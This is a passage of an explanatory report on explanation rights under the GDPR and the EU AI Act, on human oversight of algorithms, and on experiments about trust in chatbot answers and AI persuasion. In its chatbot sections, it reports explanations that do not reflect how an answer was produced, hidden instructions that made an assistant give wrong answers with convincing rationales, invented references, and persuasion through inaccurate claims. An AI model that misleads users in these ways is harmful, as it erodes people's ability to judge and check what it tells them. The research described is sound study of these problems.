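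Under Article 86, a person can ask an organisation to explain a decision based on a high-risk system's output if the decision significantly affects her in a way that she thinks harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must provide "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions in which a human played a real part. If a bank clerk weighed a score against an applicant's payslips, the bank would have to explain how the score affected the decision. But this duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, which may know little about how it works. The CJEU resolved that problem for credit agencies under the GDPR, but it could return under Article 86 when staff don't draw strongly on the score. Article 86 also gives people no right to have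 the decision changed.

These rules were due to apply to high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU adopted an amendment to the Act on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

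| Provision | Who must act | What a credit applicant gets | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15 | The company that makes the automated decision, including a credit agency whose score others rely on strongly | An explanation of how it used her data | Since 2018 |
| GDPR Article 22 | The same company | No fully automated decision without a valid exception, and a chance to contest it | Since 2018 |
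| AI Act Article 14 | The supplier of the system | A system that staff can understand and override | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system | An explanation of the system's role in the decision | Probably of little use before 2 December 2027 |

The last date is uncertain. Article 86 is in the remedies section of the Act's chapter on market surveillance, not among the high-risk duties that the EU postponed, so it may formally have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and people will find it hard to use while the rules for those systems are on hold.

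### Do explanations and appeals make a decision seem fair?

Reuben Binns and colleagues tested how people react to the kinds of explanation that companies might give under the GDPR. In *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"* (2018), they described automated decisions about matters such as loans, insurance and promotion at work, then asked people how just the decisions were. Each decision came with one of four kinds of explanation: how much each fact had counted for or against the person, what would have had to be different for a different outcome, a similar past case, or statistics about people in the same groups.

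The style of explanation mattered mainly when the same participants saw several styles. Explanations based on a similar case then tended to seem less just. When people saw only one style, the decision mattered more than how the company explained it. A real applicant gets only one explanation, so her bank probably can't make a refusal feel fair by choosing a better format. Participants also objected to things that no format would fix, such as judging a person by what similar people had done, which is how SCHUFA describes its scores.

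Yurrita, Draws and colleagues tested the effect of explanations separately from other remedies in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). In their experiment, 267 people read about a loan application that an algorithm had decided. The descriptions varied in whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the algorithm, and whether she could contest the result. Participants thought the applicant was better informed when she got an explanation, and thought the procedure was fairer when she could contest the result. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made any difference.

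This seems to conflict with *What's the Appeal?* (2022), in which Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part in the review, and a quick answer. One likely reason is that Lyons's participants compared the options directly, and people often care more about a feature when they can see the alternative. They were also choosing someone to hear a complaint rather than someone to supervise the algorithm beforehand. An applicant can tell a reviewer that her father died in the month she missed two payments, but a supervisor who approves the computer's refusals may never hear about it.

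In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues studied groups that used an algorithm to divide goods between their members. Explaining the algorithm's standard of fairness did not make its divisions seem fairer, and explaining the results had mixed effects. Divisions consistently seemed fairer when the group could adjust them. Forecasters were also more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its predictions, but they were operating the algorithm, while Lee's participants were subject to its decisions.

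The result suggests that people value influence more than information, though it doesn't transfer directly to lending because a bank can't let applicants adjust their own loans. But none of these studies can show whether appeals correct mistakes. An appeal process that never changed a decision would probably have looked just as fair to Yurrita's participants, because they knew only that the applicant could appeal.

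### Reasons a person can use

Explanations matter for more than a sense of fairness. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need them for what she calls informed self-advocacy. To look after her interests in an institution, a person has to know enough about its rules to plan around them, and enough about how it treated her to object. On this view, an applicant who can't find out why the bank refused her has lost something even if the refusal was correct, because she doesn't know what to do next.

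Vredenburgh's argument is stronger than the one from trust because it also helps determine what a good explanation contains. To pass her test, an explanation must enable the applicant to spot a false entry in her file, whether it leaves her satisfied or angry.

The obvious objection is that knowing the reason is worth little to someone who can't get the decision changed. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale raised a related worry in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), which is that a right to an explanation places the work on individuals who mostly lack the time and expertise to use it. A simple calculation shows how far the objection goes:

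mistakes corrected = wrong refusals × chance of spotting the mistake × chance of contesting it × chance that the reviewer reverses it

Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 100 people. Half of them can tell what went wrong, a fifth of those contest the refusal, and the reviewer reverses half of the contested refusals. The bank then corrects 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5 mistakes. If the explanations were good enough for all 100 people to tell what went wrong, it would correct ten. If the reviewer could not reverse refusals, the bank would correct none, however good the explanations were.

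The objection is right that an explanation can't replace the power to change a result, but an explanation can still help without that power. The applicant could correct her file before trying another lender, or take her story to a journalist. People may also need an explanation before they can challenge a result. Robodebt's tribunal had the power to cancel debts, but that didn't help people who couldn't tell what was wrong with their bills.

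Even with perfect explanations and a reviewer who reversed every contested mistake, the bank in the example would correct only 20 of the 100 mistakes, because most people wouldn't contest them. As with Robodebt, someone such as a regulator would have to look for the rest without waiting for complaints.

### Can the law make a human reviewer useful?

The right to contest a credit score depends largely on a human who is willing and able to disagree with the computer. Article 14 of the AI Act tries to help people do this by making them aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier doubt that this will work. They point out that the duty falls mainly on suppliers, although the bias also depends on the setting in which people use a system. A supplier can't control how many cases a bank gives its clerks per hour, or whether the bank demands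 a long justification from anyone who departs from the score.

They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. The law requires suppliers to make awareness possible, and it is not clear how a court would establish that a supplier had failed to do so. Awareness also might not improve decisions. In the flight simulator, students who had learned about automation errors followed fewer of the aid's wrong instructions but were no better at noticing events it had missed. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk of the bias directly, and suggest that the technical standards under the Act should draw on current research into how people work with AI.

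Article 14 also names only one way people misuse advice, which is relying on it too much. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges did worse than their risk score because they overrode it badly, and the radiologists gave good advice too little weight. A supplier that made such people more suspicious of its system might worsen their decisions.

Ben Green makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that they require oversight that the evidence suggests people can't provide. He thinks such policies can cause harm, because a government can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who supervises it, then blame that official when it fails. He proposes that agencies show that an algorithm is suitable, and that human oversight of it works, before they use it.

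Green's argument is persuasive for officials who have to approve a stream of computer decisions. It is weaker for a reviewer who hears an appeal, because the applicant brings evidence the computer lacked and the reviewer has a specific objection to examine. The reviewer could also form a view of the file before seeing the score. That order seemed to keep doctors' judgments more independent when they diagnosed skin diseases.

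The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts in its 2025 *TechDispatch* that human oversight of automated decisions can work, but only under certain conditions. The person overseeing the system must have the means to intervene, enough information to judge its output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that suit the role. An official whose managers want savings, for instance, may meet every condition except the last.

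CK's case shows how hard it can be to find all of this in one place. Dun & Bradstreet's staff could look up how her score had been calculated, but they couldn't give her a phone contract. An employee of the phone company could have, but probably knew no more than she did about the calculation.

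## Chatbots: advice in a human manner from a system that is hard to check

CK needed several court rulings to get an explanation of her credit score, while anyone who doubts a chatbot's answer can type "why?" and get a fluent paragraph within seconds. ChatGPT, Claude and similar products run on language models, which generate text piece by piece by calculating what is likely to come next. Because these products take questions in ordinary words and respond to what a person has already written, using one feels more like talking to someone than reading a score does. This human manner can make the ontological distance feel smaller, but it doesn't reduce the epistemic distance, because a large model has too many weights for anyone to trace why it produced a particular sentence.

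### Reasons written after the answer

A chatbot's explanation is more text from the same model, and the reasons in it may not be what produced the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions and recorded which answer it rated most probable. They prompted it to explain that answer only afterwards, in a second prompt, so the explanation can't have caused the answer.

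The researchers also had the model explain the same answer with different degrees of doubt. In one question, a moving cart hits a stationary cart and sticks to it, and the model had to name what the two carts then have in common. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When prompted to mention that it was not sure, it gave as a reason that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. When prompted to mention that it was sure, it left out this doubt. The doubt came from the researchers' instruction, though a reader would naturally take it as a sign of how the model had reached its answer.

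In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used hidden instructions to make an assistant based on GPT-4o give right answers to some puzzles and wrong answers to others, each with a short rationale. People who got a wrong answer could see the rationale but not the instruction behind it. A company could use the same method to make a chatbot favour its own products.

The rationale can still be useful as an argument, because anyone who knows a little physics can check whether two carts that are stuck together must have the same velocity, regardless of where the explanation came from. But someone who can't check the argument learns very little from it about whether to rely on the system. Human explanations can have the same weakness, as the pilots' false memories showed.

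### What people infer from the wording

Language models contain some information about which of their answers are likely to be wrong. For a multiple-choice question, the model's "confidence" is the probability it assigns to its chosen answer compared with the other options. Users normally see only the model's words, so Steyvers and colleagues tested how much of this information the words convey.

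In their two main experiments, 301 American participants each saw 40 answers and estimated the chance that each one was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered academic and professional questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia. All three are old models. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, so the accuracy figures are lower than they would be for an ordinary mix of questions.

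People can misjudge a chatbot's answers in two ways. The first is a calibration error:

calibration error = average gap between a person's confidence and the share of answers that are right

Suppose a woman is 90 percent confident in 60 answers, of which 33 are right, and 60 percent confident in another 40, of which 22 are right. In both groups, 55 percent are right, so her confidence is 35 points too high for the first group and 5 points too high for the second. Her calibration error is the weighted average, 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 5 = 23 points. She could eliminate it by being 55 percent confident in every answer, but she still wouldn't know which answers to reject. Her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination, and it is measured as the chance that she is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50 percent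 if she were guessing.

| Model | Answers that were right | Discrimination using the model's confidence | Discrimination by people who read its explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 78% | 59% |

People who read the explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

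In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version was a single sentence that gave only the answer and how sure the model supposedly was. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Discrimination was 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with the single sentence, a difference that could easily be chance. Most participants didn't know the subjects well, so they may have treated length as a sign of knowledge.

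### Puzzles with planted mistakes

The participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments had a better chance of catching errors, because they could solve the problems themselves. They got seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. When the researchers had the assistant give a wrong answer, they used the tempting one.

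In the first experiment, 359 people did the puzzles in a laboratory, about a third of them without the assistant. The others consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it.

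| Experiment | Right without the assistant | Right when its answer was right | Right when its answer was wrong | Assistant accuracy at which access breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The middle columns include puzzles on which people chose not to consult the assistant. The last column is the loss from wrong answers divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. In the first experiment, access to an assistant that was wrong about half the time still helped people overall, because they would have got more than half the puzzles wrong on their own. Copying its answers was therefore often reasonable, especially for people who had found ChatGPT reliable before. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when the system performs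 better than the person.

More worryingly, people with the assistant were more confident in their answers (77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for people without it), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident. In the second experiment, limiting people to 30 seconds per puzzle made them less accurate but had no clear effect on how well they told good advice from bad.

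Shaw and Nave interpret these results with a new theory. Psychologists often distinguish fast intuition (System 1) from slow deliberation (System 2), and the theory adds AI as an external System 3. The experiments show that people adopt wrong answers and become more confident, but both findings are equally consistent with AI being simply a source of advice. Following a wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone didn't think, since they may have read the rationale carefully and found it convincing.

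The harm from following a chatbot's answers without checking them depends on how often the model is wrong. If a newer model got one puzzle in 100 wrong, people who followed 80 percent of its wrong answers would make less than one extra mistake per 100 puzzles. But each check would also be less likely to catch a mistake, so people would have less reason to check, and a larger share of the remaining mistakes would probably get through.

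### When people stop admitting that they don't know

People who doubt an answer can also decline to give one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do this when they have AI advice. In five experiments published in July 2026, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

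In the first four experiments, people with access to AI decided for each question whether to ask for its advice. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines. Some participants in Studies 2 to 4 gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Study | Paid for accuracy? | Questions declined without AI | Questions declined with AI |
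|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In Study 2, without payment, access to AI cut accuracy from 28 to 10 percent, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Payment led people to ask for advice less often and made those with AI somewhat more accurate, but those with AI still declined far fewer questions than people without it. Under this payment rule, answering pays off on average only if the chance of being right is above 50 percent. People with AI were right at most 17 percent of the time, so on average they lost money by answering.

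Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain the result, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and someone whose chatbot is usually right about films could reasonably expect it to know the colour of a uniform. The researchers also tried the newer models GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. With one of those models, answering more often might have been a good decision. The experiments do show that people made little allowance for the kind of question. A system trained mostly on text is likely to get a minor visual detail wrong when hardly anyone has written about it.

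### Is it the human manner?

There is little evidence that people trust chatbots because of their conversational style. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, most of them in computer science. How human-like students found ChatGPT did not significantly predict how much they trusted it. How expert they found it and how they judged its ethical risks were much better predictors. Frequent users trusted it more than infrequent users (3.4 compared with 2.9 out of 5), perhaps because people use what they already trust. Students who thought they understood how language models work trusted it slightly less.

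This agrees with the experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, in which people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious did not take its advice more often. But both studies only compared people with different impressions of the same chatbot. A large study of persuasion offers better evidence because it changed how an AI wrote.

### Arguments from people and machines

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK discuss a policy issue by text with an AI or a human trying to change their minds. The AI systems were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. The best performers could win £1,000.

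Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how much further each persuader moved their ratings than a chat about a non-political topic did.

| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
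| Elite debaters after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | About 13 |

(The two AI figures follow from the published gaps between AI and the human groups.)

Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from this volume. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when limited, and persuaders who made more claims generally changed people's minds more. The limited AI was less persuasive even though it seemed more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, but its messages also contained less information.

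The number of claims is probably not the full explanation. After coaching, the debaters made about 4.6 claims per conversation, a figure calculated from the published increase of 1.6 claims, or 54 percent. They were still as persuasive as the limited AI, which made more than twice as many claims, so they evidently persuaded people in other ways too.

An AI can persuade people who don't trust AI, because a good argument can convince someone who distrusts the speaker. Hackenburg and colleagues also didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or a machine, so the results can't show how people respond to a persuader they know is an AI. Most policy questions have no agreed right answer, so a 13-point change isn't evidence that people relied on the AI too much or too little.

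But participants accepted factual claims they could not easily check. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate (correlation 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also linked to persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. Similarly, Steyvers and colleagues found that readers grew more confident as explanations got longer but were no better at spotting wrong answers.

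The AI also affected what people did with their money. In another experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser, or had a neutral chat, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence. The canvassers raised it by about 7 pence, although their firm had raised funds for the charity for seven years.

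Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A single conversation therefore seems unlikely to change someone's views permanently. However, many people talk to chatbots every day, and the study did not test repeated conversations.

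### AI as an authority

People who treat a source as an authority accept what it tells them without needing to follow its reasons, as patients often do with doctors. In *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, Milella and Cabitza (2026) use "algority" for the tendency to treat algorithms as such an authority where one might otherwise defer to a human expert. They surveyed 610 people, starting with computer science students in Milan, who then helped recruit others. They asked respondents about their trust in automation and about imagined situations, such as whether they would prefer an AI or a human to judge a criminal case.

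People who trusted automation more were more willing to see AI replace experts, but the correlation was only 0.26, so trust accounts for about 7 percent of the variation. For criminal cases, the correlation was 0.18, or about 3 percent of the variation. People with more respect for traditional authority were slightly less willing to have an AI judge criminals (−0.11), so the authority people give to machines doesn't seem to be an extension of the authority they give to institutions.

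The survey is weak evidence about chatbots. Its questions were about AI in general, and most of it took place in the year or so after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A preference about an imagined trial doesn't show whether someone would accept an actual answer without checking it. The film experiments come closer to measuring AI's authority in practice, because people with access to AI gave answers when they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know.

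Another possibility is that people turn to AI because they have lost trust in each other. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas call this "deferred trust". They suggest that the Colombian students who trusted people less chose AI more often because their distrust led them to rely on a source that seemed more neutral or competent.

The design makes that hard to establish. Students had to choose one of five guides, three of them human, so a student who avoided the human guides had only AI and voice assistants left. Distrust of people could therefore lead more students to choose AI even if it didn't change their opinion of it. On average, the students also reported more trust in adults and peers than in AI. A better test would be to lower people's trust in a human adviser and then measure whether they gave more weight to a chatbot's advice.

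### Doubts, sources and answering first

A chatbot's wording could help people tell good answers from bad ones. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only the cases where low-confidence answers had come with "I am not sure", high-confidence answers with "I am sure", and so on. In those cases, people's confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

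But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They had learned when to doubt the model but didn't know enough to correct it. When people across these experiments rejected the model's answer, their own was right only 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the answer they rejected. They also had to choose one of the options, and a model's honest expression of doubt should be more useful to someone who can decline to answer or ask an expert. But Marcoccia and colleagues note that language models are notorious for rarely expressing uncertainty.

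Citing sources could make an answer easier to check, if the sources exist and the user opens them. A postgraduate whom Bouyzourn and Birch call Ishaan began to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, but stopped relying on it for complex work after he looked up its references and found that some did not exist. Other students may not have checked. Confidence in ChatGPT's references was the strongest correlate of overall trust in the survey, even though they were known to be unreliable. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a list of sources could make a chatbot seem more trustworthy to people who never open them.

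Asking users to answer first has a mixed record. In the skin-cancer experiment, it left final accuracy about the same. Participants in Colombatto's experiment always answered before seeing ChatGPT's supposed choice, yet they still often switched to it. Answering first would at least let people notice gaps in their knowledge before a fluent paragraph makes them feel they know the answer.

The most promising result comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which gave participants rewards and feedback. With these, people who consulted the assistant rejected 42 percent of its wrong answers instead of 20 percent, and accepted 92 percent of its right ones instead of 88 percent, so they had become more selective rather than just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Payment alone did fairly little in the film experiments, which suggests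 that feedback mattered, although the tasks were very different. Feedback is much easier to give on a puzzle than on most of the questions people bring to a chatbot. Someone who asks whether a mole looks harmless may not find out for years whether the answer was right.
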